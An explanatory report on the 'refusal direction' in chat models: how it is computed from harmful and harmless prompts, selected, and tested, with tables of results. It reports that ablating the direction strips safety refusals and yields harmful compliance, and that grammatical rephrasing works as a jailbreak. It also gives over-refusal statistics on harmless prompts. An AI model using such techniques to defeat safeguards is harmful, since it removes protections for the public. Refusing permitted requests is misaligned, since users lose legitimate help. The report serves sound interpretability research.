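# The refusal direction in chat language models: how it is computed and what its projection predicts

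## Refusal and the activations it is read from

The refusal direction is a vector in a chat model's internal activations. Researchers compute it by running harmful and harmless requests through the model and subtracting the average activation on the harmless requests from the average on the harmful ones. In many open models (those whose weights anyone can download), adding this vector during a run makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer many harmful ones. Researchers disagree about how much of refusal the vector accounts for and whether it represents refusal or something close to it, such as harm.

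A refusal is a reply that declines, usually with an apology, to give the user something the developer does not want the model to provide, such as instructions for a weapon. A base model, which has been trained only on general text, does not refuse reliably. Developers teach it to in fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training in which the model learns to follow instructions but turn down those that would help somebody do harm. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe the resulting models as obeying benign requests and refusing harmful ones.

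The training often causes over-refusal, meaning that the model refuses harmless requests, in many cases because they resemble harmful ones. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a service for testing model safety, gives the example "how to kill a Python process", a routine question about stopping a program. On the safe prompts in *XSTest* (2023), an early collection of prompts that sound unsafe, GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused another 2%. A Mistral model refused almost none, but it fully refused 9.6% when the testers put a safety instruction before the conversation. Among later, larger collections, *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 such prompts, and *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones of the same types. Harmless prompts that a model refuses also help show whether a signal tracks harm or refusal, which is hard to tell from most requests because the two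 usually occur together.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers: 4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta with seven billion parameters. That vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the same model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a part known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each one adds its output to what is already there:

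vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. It starts as a fixed vector for the token, called the embedding, and each layer adds two more terms. After the last layer, the model turns the sum into a probability for each possible next token. In this report, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token.

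With causal attention, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. An activation read halfway through a request therefore can't depend on the second half. Chat templates add tokens after the user's request, which are convenient places to read activations because activations there can depend on the whole request.

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed arrangement of special tokens that marks who is speaking. The template tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply are called post-instruction tokens. Llama 3 has five: a marker that ends the user's turn, three tokens that announce the assistant as the next speaker, and a blank line. At these positions, the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply. Whatever inclines it towards refusing must therefore be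 present in the activations by the last of these tokens, or at least be computable from the activations at earlier tokens.

The post-instruction tokens also have the advantage of being the same for every prompt, so their embeddings are the same too. If the activations at the final blank line differ between two requests, attention must have carried the difference there from the request. The last token of the instruction also comes at the end of the request, but it varies from prompt to prompt, and nothing at that point has marked the request as finished.

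### Projection and cosine similarity

A direction is a vector of which only the orientation matters, so researchers usually rescale it to a unit vector, which has length 1. They measure how much of an activation lies along it by taking the dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. With a unit vector, the dot product equals the projection, the signed length of the activation's component along the direction. A negative projection means the activation points partly the opposite way.

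The residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of the embedding and every attention and MLP output up to that point, so its projection onto the refusal direction is the sum of their projections. Researchers can therefore work out which layers contributed to it.

Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the length of the activation. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the activation and the direction. It always has the same sign as the projection, but the two measures can rank prompts differently. For example, if the direction lies along the first axis of a two-dimensional space, prompt A might have the activation (6, 8), with length 10, and prompt B the activation (4, 3), with length 5. A has the larger projection (6 versus 4), but B has the higher cosine similarity (0.8 versus 0.6) because its projection is a larger share of its activation's length.

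There are reasons to use either cosine similarity or projection. In most current open models, every attention and MLP layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so the layer's input depends on the share of the activation that lies along the refusal direction, which cosine similarity measures. Interventions on the direction add or remove an absolute amount, which the projection measures. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) scores activations by dot product, while Arditi and colleagues plot cosine similarity to show how strongly prompts express the refusal direction. A finding about one measure may not hold for the other unless the activations are of similar length.

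### Deciding what counts as a refusal

To test whether an activation predicts refusal, researchers first have to decide which replies are refusals. The easiest method is to search each reply for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The refusal rate is then the share of prompts in a set whose replies contain such a phrase. This method can wrongly count sympathetic replies as refusals. *sudoLLM* (2025) reports one such reply to a medical question, which opened "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and went on to give advice. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) reports a related problem with replies that object at first and then comply. Phrase matching also misses refusals in unusual words. Still, when *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) checked part of its results by hand, phrase matching had caught most refusals of harmless prompts that resemble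 harmful ones, and it differed only slightly from human labels on harmful prompts. It is probably good enough for comparing refusal rates before and after an intervention, provided the intervention does not also change the model's phrasing.

A judge model, a second language model that classifies the reply, handles varied wording better than phrase matching does, but it may measure something other than refusal. Arditi and colleagues pair their phrase list with Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that labels a reply safe or unsafe. A rambling reply that neither declines nor contains anything dangerous is safe but is not a refusal, and they show cases where the two measures disagree. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared phrase matching with the later Llama Guard 3 on Google's Gemma models. On fine-tuned models, the classifier usually found less over-refusal than phrase matching did.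 On the base model it found more, 3.2% against 0.4%, plausibly because a base model seldom uses the stock phrases when it declines. A judge can also refuse to classify a reply, which *Think Before Refusal* (2025) gives as a reason to use phrase matching followed by human review.

The third measure can be computed without generating a reply. For each model, Arditi and colleagues list the tokens that typically open a refusal and add up the probabilities the model gives them as its first output token. If the total is P, the refusal metric is the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). A P of 0.5 gives 0, a P of 0.9 gives about 2.2, and a P of 0.01 gives about −4.6. The metric takes only one pass through the model, so it suits a search over hundreds of candidate directions, and it detects shifts too small to change the reply. But it depends only on the first token, which can be the same in a refusal and a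 helpful answer. For Llama 3 the listed token is "I", as in "I cannot", and one of the Llama 3 answers printed in the same paper opens "I'm happy to help!" The list also has to change with the language, and *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) built a separate one for each.

All these measures are weak on partial refusals, in which a model declines the dangerous part of a request and helps with the rest. *OR-Bench* calls refusal "a false binary" because such replies are possible. Any figure for how well the projection predicts refusal depends in part on how the researchers classify them.

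The usual metric for such predictions is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores above a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, so projection and cosine similarity can give different AUROCs on the same activations if they rank the prompts differently.

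A common alternative to the projection is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations at a given layer and token. A successful probe shows that those activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it.

Testing whether the model uses the direction requires an intervention. In activation addition, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs. In directional ablation, they remove the activation's component along the direction, which sets the projection to zero. Either intervention could change the model's behaviour merely by disturbing its activations, so a careful study repeats the intervention with a random vector of equal size as a control. This control is a stronger test for addition than for ablation. In 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically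 about 1/64 of the activation's length, so ablating it removes very little and is unlikely to change the model's behaviour.

### From contrasting activations to a refusal direction

Contrasting activations to find a concept was already a widely used method in 2023, and in October of that year Zou and colleagues applied it to harm. They ran 64 pairs of instructions, each with one harmful and one benign, through the chat model Vicuna-13B and extracted the main axis along which the paired activations differed. Using the dot product of a new instruction's activations with that axis, they could classify the instruction as harmful or harmless with over 90% accuracy. They then added jailbreaks, which are text meant to get a model past its safety training. With one jailbreak, an optimised string of near-nonsense, the model refused only 16% of harmful instructions, but the classification accuracy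 stayed above 90%.

Adding the vector to the activations raised refusals under that jailbreak to 81%, but on prompts with no jailbreak, it lowered the share of benign instructions that the model followed from 94% to 86%. So a vector for harm could already produce refusals, including unwanted ones. However, the two sets of instructions came from different collections, one written to test safety and the other taken from users' conversations, so some of the 90% may reflect style instead of harm.

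Zou and colleagues found their axis with principal component analysis, which looks for the line of greatest variation. The refusal direction is computed with a simpler method, difference-in-means, which subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. Belrose gave a theoretical argument for this method in a post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Later papers date the post to 2023. Belrose allows that the labels "harmful" and "harmless" may only loosely match the property the model uses, but assumes that a linear readout of that property would predict the labels better than a constant guess. Under standard loss functions, every such readout must then rise along the difference in means. Any other direction has a component perpendicular to the difference in means, and for some permitted readout that component lowers the result by an arbitrarily large amount. If nobody knows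 which property the model uses, the difference in means is therefore the best direction to add in the worst case.

A readout of harm and a readout of refusal can both meet Belrose's condition, so the theorem does not show which of them an edit has moved. The theorem also covers only edits. Belrose notes that the same direction is unusually robust for reading concepts out of activations, but leaves explaining this to future work.

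In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (December 2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues contrasted the model's answers instead of the users' requests. They wrote out each multiple-choice question twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that showed a behaviour and once with the letter of its opposite. They then averaged the difference in activations at that letter to get a vector for the behaviour. Refusal was one of seven behaviours they tried. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the refusing answer was 0.78 without intervention, 0.86 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. These are moderate shifts on questions with two options, and Arditi and colleagues later observed that the vector had much less effect on refusals in free text.

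In their own paper, posted on 17 June 2024 and presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that year, Arditi and colleagues went back to contrasting requests. They used difference-in-means at the post-instruction tokens and reported that a single direction per model controlled refusal in 13 open chat models. They named this vector the "refusal direction" for what it does when researchers add or remove it, and made no claim about what it represents, which could be refusal, harm, danger or something with no neat label.

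## How the direction is computed and chosen

Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They drew the harmful ones at random from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, three public collections of requests that a chat model ought to refuse. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as "Put together a memorial day speech". They set aside another 32 of each kind for validation, taking the harmful ones from a fourth collection, HarmBench, and made sure none of these requests appeared in their later tests.

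They then ran the 256 training prompts through the model and recorded the residual stream at every layer and every post-instruction token. For each layer l and token position i, they computed

r(l, i) = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

with both means taken at the same layer and position. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, so this gives 160 candidate vectors. The length of each one is the distance between the two averages. Arditi and colleagues add the vector at its full length, but they rescale it to length 1 before ablating it.

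### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation had only two numbers instead of thousands, and the average activation was (4, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, −2) for harmless ones. Then r = (4 − 1, 2 − (−2)) = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8).

If a new prompt has the activation (2, 1), its projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The harmful average projects to 4.0 and the harmless average to −1.0, so the new prompt is three-fifths of the way from the harmless average to the harmful one along the direction. The projections of the two averages always differ by the length of r, which is 5 here.

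A projection of zero has no special meaning in this example. The harmless average is −1.0, and the midpoint between the two averages is 1.5. Directional ablation sets every projection to zero, so it would move a typical harmless prompt slightly towards the harmful average. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) therefore also tests a version that sets the projection to the harmless average.

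### Choosing one candidate

To choose among the candidates, Arditi and colleagues tried each one on the validation prompts and took three measurements:

- **Removing refusal.** They ablated the candidate and averaged the refusal metric over the harmful prompts.
- **Causing refusal.** They added the candidate and averaged the refusal metric over the harmless prompts. This average had to be above 0, the point at which a refusal token becomes more likely than not to open the reply.
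- **Side effects.** They ran the harmless prompts with and without ablation and compared the model's next-token probabilities using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. It had to be below 0.1.

Among the candidates that met both conditions, they chose the one whose removal lowered the refusal metric most. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a candidate that close to the output might simply be the direction that makes the model write "I" or "As". Ablating it would stop the model from opening with its usual refusal words, which would lower the refusal metric without showing much about how the model comes to refuse. For the largest models, the whole search took about an hour.

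The table gives the result for each of the 13 models, with layers counted from zero.

| Model | Chosen layer | Token, counted from the end | Refusal metric on harmful prompts, vector ablated | Refusal metric on harmless prompts, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 1st | −4.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 1st | −5.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 1st | −5.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 1st | −4.2 | 1.9 |
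| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 5th | −6.7 | 2.0 |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 1st | −11.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 2nd | −14.4 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 1st | −12.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14 of 32 | 1st | −5.3 | 5.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26 of 40 | 1st | −4.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 21 of 80 | 1st | −4.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 of 32 | 5th | −9.7 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 25 of 80 | 5th | −7.8 | 0.1 |

The chosen layer ranges from about a quarter of the way through Llama 2 70B to more than three-quarters of the way through Qwen 72B. Qwen 72B's chosen layer, 62, is just short of the cutoff at 64, so a later layer might have been chosen without the cutoff. Llama 3 70B's vector only just met the condition on causing refusal. For both Llama 3 models, the best vector came from the marker that ends the user's turn, and for most of the other models it came from the last token before the reply.

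The table lists the places where the difference between the averages makes the most effective vector. Refusal may be determined elsewhere, because something that layer 10 adds to the residual stream may still be there at layer 20. Arditi and colleagues say that their procedure relies on several heuristics and is probably not optimal. They present their work as proof that such a direction exists, not as a study of how best to find it.

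Later researchers have changed the procedure. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, uses 450 prompts of each kind, only the last token, and layers at fixed depths, such as 36% and 75% of the way through the model. Two papers can therefore use "the refusal direction" to mean different vectors in the same model.

### Why researchers use averages instead of a trained probe

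An alternative is to train a probe to tell harmful from harmless activations and use the direction along which its score rises. This usually separates the two groups better. In the example above, suppose both groups are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. The averages are further apart on the second axis, but the groups overlap much more there. The best linear classifier therefore relies mostly on the first axis and points along (3, 0.25), which has a cosine similarity of 0.66 with r. Its AUROC would be 0.99, compared with 0.86 for the projection onto r.

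A direction that classifies prompts more accurately can still work less well when added to an activation. Suppose the model computes harmfulness as the activation's second number minus its first. This score averages −2 on the harmful prompts and −3 on the harmless ones, so it is slightly higher for harmful prompts. Adding r = (3, 4) to an activation raises the score by 1. Adding the classifier's direction, (3, 0.25), lowers it by 2.75, so the model would treat the request as less harmful.

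Belrose's worst-case argument covers cases like this one. It relies on a result that Belrose proves in the EleutherAI post: if a linear readout beats a constant guess, its output must increase along r. If the output did not increase along r, its average on harmful prompts would be no higher than its average on harmless ones. Under the usual loss functions, replacing each output with its group's average never increases the loss. When the harmful average is no higher than the harmless one, a single constant guess does at least as well as the two averages, so the readout can't beat a constant guess.

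A follow-up post from EleutherAI gives a similar result for erasing a concept. In the example, ablating r moves the harmful and harmless averages to the same point, (1.6, −1.2). Once the averages are equal, no linear readout at that layer and token, including the classifier that had an AUROC of 0.99, can predict the labels better than a constant guess. The result concerns averages over a set of prompts, so it doesn't guarantee that the model has lost all information about whether any one prompt is harmful, or that a nonlinear readout would fail.

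It isn't clear how often the worst case occurs in real models, but the two methods do give different vectors. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, computed both from the same prompts in Gemma 2 9B and found a cosine similarity of 0.68. Some of that difference is probably arbitrary. They had only ten prompts per group and 3,584 numbers per activation, and they point out that any linear classifier can separate so few points perfectly. Many directions therefore work equally well, and training happens to find one of them. Averaging gives only one answer for a given set of prompts, which is a practical reason to prefer it when prompts are scarce.

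### Choosing a direction without refusal words

Arditi and colleagues' search relies on the refusal metric, which can count a helpful opening as a refusal. Siu and colleagues object that it also misses refusals that begin "Here's why I cannot help". Their method, COSMIC, chooses between candidate directions by comparing activations.

They compute the candidates as before, using 180 training prompts of each kind and the last five post-instruction tokens. They then find the tenth of the layers at which the average harmful and harmless activations have the lowest cosine similarity, on the assumption that refusal is most visible there. At those layers, each candidate gets the score

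cos(harmless prompts with r added, harmful prompts) + cos(harmful prompts with r ablated, harmless prompts)

where each term compares average activations. A good candidate makes harmless prompts look like harmful ones inside the model when added, and makes harmful prompts look like harmless ones when ablated. Siu and colleagues keep the exclusion of late layers and the limit on side effects. That limit still depends on the model's output probabilities, so the method does without refusal words but not entirely without outputs.

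On eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the vectors COSMIC chose were mostly about as effective as those from the original search, and occasionally worse. COSMIC's advantage appeared when Siu and colleagues used a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to make six models refuse everything. A search based on refusal words can't work in that case, because the replies to harmful and harmless prompts look alike. When only the validation prompts included the instruction, ablating the vector COSMIC chose worked about as well as usual. The share of harmful test prompts that got an unsafe answer stayed within two percentage points of its value without the instruction. Adding the vector was less reliable. In Llama 3.1 70B, it made the model refuse 46% of harmless prompts, down 24 percentage points from the result without the instruction.

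COSMIC has its own weakness because its score compares whole activations. If harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic, a vector that makes the activations for a grammar question resemble those for a hacking question will score well, whether or not the model then refuses. Siu and colleagues check the vectors against actual replies only after choosing them.

### What else differs between the two sets of prompts

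This problem isn't specific to COSMIC, because a difference in means includes every average difference between the two sets of prompts. The harmful prompts ask for something dangerous, and the model refuses them, but they also cover different topics from the Alpaca prompts (fraud, malware and violence rather than things like grammar and college) and were written for different purposes and in different styles. Reading the activations at the post-instruction tokens doesn't remove these differences, because attention can carry the request's topic and style to those tokens.

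Harm and refusal are the hardest properties to separate. Arditi and colleagues dropped any harmful validation or test prompt with a refusal metric below 0, and any harmless one with a metric above 0. This makes sense for testing whether an intervention changes refusal, since ablation can't stop the model refusing a prompt it already answers. But in the prompts that remain, harm and refusal always occur together, so these prompts can't show whether the vector tracks harm or refusal.

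Researchers should be able to control for topic fairly easily by choosing harmless prompts on the same subjects as the harmful ones. Petrov (2026) did this with a small Qwen model in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*. The resulting directions had almost no effect on refusal, while directions computed against general harmless prompts had a large effect. The usual refusal direction may therefore mostly represent topic.

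Petrov instead argues that matching cancels so much of the difference that the remaining vector is too short to matter. That can't be right for ablation as Arditi and colleagues define it, because they first rescale the direction to length 1. Noise is a more likely problem, because when most of the difference cancels, what remains depends more on which prompts happen to be in the sets. The experiment used one model, ten test prompts per setting and a more complicated way of extracting directions than plain averaging, so it mainly shows that the choice of harmless prompts can matter a great deal.

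The choice of harmful prompts matters too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions from 11 categories of refusal. All of them produced refusals when added, but the typical kind of refusal differed. Khindkar and Povarova found something similar in Gemma 2 9B. They added the usual harmful-minus-harmless vector on questions the model already declined to answer, such as "What is your system prompt?" The model mostly kept declining, but it began to mention harm and illegality. At twice the vector's natural strength, such language rose from 2.6 to 10.4 hits per 100 tokens, while random vectors of equal size left it between 1.1 and 2.2. They used only ten questions, but the effect appeared in all of them. So the vector seems to carry some information about how the model words a refusal, as well as whether it refuses.

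### Grammar and phrasing

A 2026 forum analysis makes the stronger claim that the refusal direction mainly reflects register, meaning the style of a text. It compares commands with statements on harmful and neutral subjects, for example a request for a tutorial on making a bomb, the same request about a candle, and a factual sentence about each. In all nine models, whether the text was a command or a statement explained far more of the variation in projection than whether its subject was harmful or neutral.

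The design is sensible, but the direction differs from the one Arditi and colleagues study. It comes from pairs of reply phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", and from activations averaged over all tokens halfway through the model's layers. Some of the nine models had no safety training, so they had little refusal for a direction to represent. The statements also aren't requests, so a model has nothing to refuse, and their projections onto a true refusal direction might well be low for that reason alone.

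The analysis tries to answer the first objection by computing a second direction from pairs of commands that differ only in subject, and this direction also follows register. However, it uses principal component analysis of the differences within pairs. This method normally subtracts the average difference, which a difference-in-means vector would have kept, before finding the main axis of variation. The analysis also doesn't intervene on the model or measure refusal. It gives a good reason to control for phrasing, but it can't show that the usual refusal direction is about grammar.

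In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 similar but harmless ones, all phrased as commands, and used a language model to rewrite each in seven other grammatical forms with the same meaning. Each of the 16 chat models they tested was more likely to comply with harmful requests in at least one of these forms than with the commands. The conditional had the largest effect, raising the share of harmful requests that succeeded at least once in ten attempts by between 15 and 71 percentage points. A simple harm classifier trained on commands alone was only about 70% accurate, but it did about as well on every other form. The information about harm therefore seems to have still been present in the models, even though they refused less.

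In an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, one feature (one of many directions into which a separate network breaks down the activations) responds to imperative verbs. Strengthening it increased the projection onto the refusal direction and made the model refuse every harmful request that it had previously answered in a non-imperative form. Strengthening random features made it refuse only 18% of those requests. The imperative feature also made the model refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones and that it had previously answered, depending on the form of the request. But a control experiment found no evidence that phrasing an everyday request as a command makes the model refuse it.

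Phrasing therefore affects the refusal direction, but mostly when the request already looks harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) varied harm and alarming vocabulary independently and also found that refusal depended mainly on harm. Alarming words had a smaller effect on harmless requests.

### Comparing refused prompts with answered ones

To separate refusal from harmfulness, researchers can group prompts by whether the model refused them instead of by whether the request is harmful. For example, they can take the average activation on harmful prompts that the model refused and subtract the average on harmful prompts that it answered, which keeps harm roughly constant. They can make the same comparison among harmless prompts if the model refuses some of those too (over-refusal).

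It is hard to find enough prompts because a well-trained model answers few plainly harmful requests. The ones it does answer are probably milder or more ambiguous, so the refused and answered prompts would again differ in harmfulness. Jailbreaks would supply more answered requests, but they change the wording. Petrov wrote 18 pairs by hand, each with one prompt that the model refused and one on the same topic that it answered. The directions that had worked in the earlier test overlapped with the differences between the two prompts in each pair only slightly more than the directions that had failed. If that holds more widely, a vector can closely resemble the difference between refused and answered prompts and still have little effect on refusal.

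One of the COSMIC experiments comes close to the opposite comparison, in which refusal stays the same and harm varies. Siu and colleagues added the system prompt that makes a model refuse everything to the training prompts as well as the validation prompts. The harmful-minus-harmless vector therefore came from two sets of prompts that the model refused equally. In Llama 3.1 70B, ablating this vector led to unsafe answers on 78% of harmful test prompts, compared with 83% when the training prompts were used without it. With the system prompt added, the rate rose from 63% to 84% in Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 89% to 17% in Qwen2.5 72B.

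For the Llama models, the contrast in replies doesn't seem to be necessary, which suggests that harm is a large part of what the vector captures. The Qwen result suggests the reverse. Neither result is conclusive, because a model that refuses every prompt because it was told to may still have a stronger tendency to refuse the harmful ones, even if its replies don't show it.

### Control and prediction

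Arditi and colleagues choose the candidate direction that removes refusal most effectively. When selecting it, they don't check how well its projection separates prompts that the model refuses from prompts that it answers. Some later researchers use optimisation to search for an effective direction.

A vector can do well on one of these goals and badly on the other. In the two-dimensional example, the trained classifier was much better at telling the groups apart, but adding its direction could push the model the wrong way. Near the output, a direction that represents the token "I" might predict very well whether Llama 3 is about to write "I cannot". The selection rules exclude that direction, which is right if the aim is to learn how refusal comes about.

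Filtering the validation prompts adds to the problem. Arditi and colleagues chose their vectors without any harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses, and these are the prompts for which prediction is most useful. Someone looking for the best predictor would include them and pick the layer and token with the highest AUROC, which might well give a different vector. The refusal direction could therefore have strong control over refusal and still have a mediocre AUROC.

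## The case that one direction controls refusal

The main evidence that the refusal direction strongly controls refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues. They claim that refusal is "mediated by a one-dimensional subspace" in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. A one-dimensional subspace is a line through zero, so it contains one direction and its opposite. "Mediated" means that harmful requests lead to refusals through that line. More precisely, Arditi and colleagues argue that a single direction in each model is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

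The models come from five families. For safety, developers trained the Gemma and Llama models with preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the replies that raters prefer, and the Qwen and Yi models with ordinary fine-tuning on example replies. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on one training method.

In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a forum post from April 2024 that previewed their paper, Arditi and colleagues describe how they came to this claim. They first tried to trace the circuit behind refusal, meaning the particular neurons and attention heads that produce it. They found its rough outlines but gained little insight from them. They then guessed that many different harmful requests produce the same intermediate signal, and that the model refuses once this signal is in the residual stream. Requests for malware and for a forged document,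 for example, would produce the signal through different computations, but the model would respond to it in the same way. If so, erasing the signal should stop refusals, and inserting it should cause them.

In a comment on the post, one of the project's supervisors said it was already "standard wisdom" that most concepts correspond to a single direction. On that view, it isn't surprising that a refusal direction exists. It is more surprising that removing it is enough to stop most refusals, because a model could easily have several independent ways to refuse.

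### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* what "necessary" and "sufficient" mean in experiments that overwrite part of a model's activations. (Nanda also co-wrote the refusal paper.) Activations are necessary for a behaviour if disrupting them breaks it and sufficient if restoring them alone brings it back, and they can have either property without the other.

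If removing one direction stops the model from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, at least for the kinds of prompts in the experiment. This rules out two simple arrangements. In the first, the model refuses only when two signals are both present, so adding one of them to a harmless prompt would not cause a refusal. In the second, either signal is enough, so the model would still refuse a harmful prompt after one of them was removed.

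More than one direction could be both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Suppose a signal along one direction, A, produces a signal along another, B, and B produces the refusal. Removing either signal would stop the refusal, and adding either would cause it. So the claim that one direction controls refusal doesn't mean that only one can, and *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports whole families of directions that control it.

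Calling a direction "sufficient" also assumes that the rest of the model is working normally. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring one late neuron is enough to bring back the answer, although the model normally needs an earlier attention head and both words to activate that neuron. Similarly, adding the refusal direction halfway through a model can show that the later layers turn it into a refusal, but not how the earlier layers produce it from a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues say they don't fully understand that earlier step.

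### The two interventions

To test whether the direction is sufficient, Arditi and colleagues use activation addition. At the layer where they computed the vector r, they change each activation x to

x′ = x + r

They add the vector at every token but only at that one layer. It then stays in the residual stream unless a later layer writes its opposite.

To test whether the direction is necessary, they use directional ablation. If r̂ is r rescaled to length 1, each activation becomes

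x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

This formula subtracts the part of x that lies along r̂. It is applied at every token and layer, once after attention and once after the MLP. In Llama 3 8B, that makes 64 edits per token, compared with one for addition.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which uses the same method on a different behaviour, explains that ablating a direction at only one layer would let later layers write it back in. Ablating everywhere also deals with some kinds of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which take over when the component that normally does a job is disrupted. If a backup writes to the refusal direction, ablation erases that output too. A backup that uses a different direction could still produce a refusal, so the loss of refusal under ablation is stronger evidence that one direction controls it.

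In the two-dimensional example, r was (3, 4), r̂ was (0.6, 0.8), and a new prompt had the activation (2, 1), with a projection of 2. Ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new projection is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and the component perpendicular to r stays the same.

Adding r to the original activation gives (5, 5), with a projection of 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Addition raises every projection by 5, the length of r, so it moves the average harmless prompt from −1 to 4, the harmful average. The example prompt started 3 above the harmless average, so it ends 3 above the harmful average. In the April post, Arditi and colleagues avoided this by setting every prompt's projection to the harmful average, which would move the example to (3.2, 2.6).

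### Effects on refusal

The ablation experiment used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection covering ten kinds of harm, including fraud, malware and invasion of privacy. Each model wrote replies of up to 512 tokens, always taking the most probable next token. The experiment scored the replies for refusal with a list of refusal phrases and for safety with Llama Guard 2. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the requests. Ablation lowered the refusal rates and led to unsafe replies. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%.

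A model can reply without refusing and still fail to do what the user asked. Arditi and colleagues also ran several of the models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and used its classifier to check whether each reply carried out the request. Ablation raised the share of requests carried out from 7.0% to 79.2% in Qwen 7B, from 9.5% to 84.3% in Qwen 14B and from 8.5% to 78.0% in Qwen 72B. Without a system prompt, the ablated Llama 2 models carried out 79.9% of the requests at 7 billion parameters, 61.0% at 13 billion and 62.9% at 70 billion. With Llama 2's default system prompt, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful content, the ablated models still refused much of the time and carried out only 4% to 23% of the requests.

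Between about a sixth and two-fifths of the requests failed even without Llama 2's system prompt. Some of these failures are probably refusals that persisted after ablation, and others may be attempts to comply that were too vague or confused to count.

The addition experiment used 100 harmless requests sampled from Alpaca. The models typically answer such requests, but they refused when the vector was added. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that "it can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

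The strength of this effect varied a lot between models. With the vector added, Llama 3 8B's refusal metric averaged 7.7 on the harmless validation prompts, which corresponds to a probability above 99.9% that the reply opens with a refusal token. Llama 3 70B's metric averaged 0.1, which corresponds to only about 53%. Even that may overestimate refusals, since a helpful answer can also open with "I". The evidence that the direction is sufficient to cause refusal is therefore weak for Llama 3 70B.

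The selection procedure may partly explain this result, because it ranks candidates by how well they remove refusal. Another candidate, or a larger multiple of the same one, might have caused more refusals. Siu and colleagues' vector for the later Llama 3.1 70B made it refuse about 70% of harmless prompts under ordinary conditions, so a model's size alone doesn't seem to prevent a vector from causing refusals.

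In the April post, Arditi and colleagues call the addition result unsurprising because Zou and colleagues had already caused some unwanted refusals by adding a vector for harm. The ablation result was more novel, and it is better evidence that refusal usually depends on this direction, because addition shows only that the direction can cause refusal.

### Side effects

A model that could no longer write sensible text would also stop refusing, so Arditi and colleagues checked whether ablation damages other abilities. They ran standard benchmarks on models with the ablation made permanent, which is mathematically equivalent to ablating during each run. MMLU tests academic knowledge, ARC tests school science, GSM8K tests arithmetic word problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in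 each family.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
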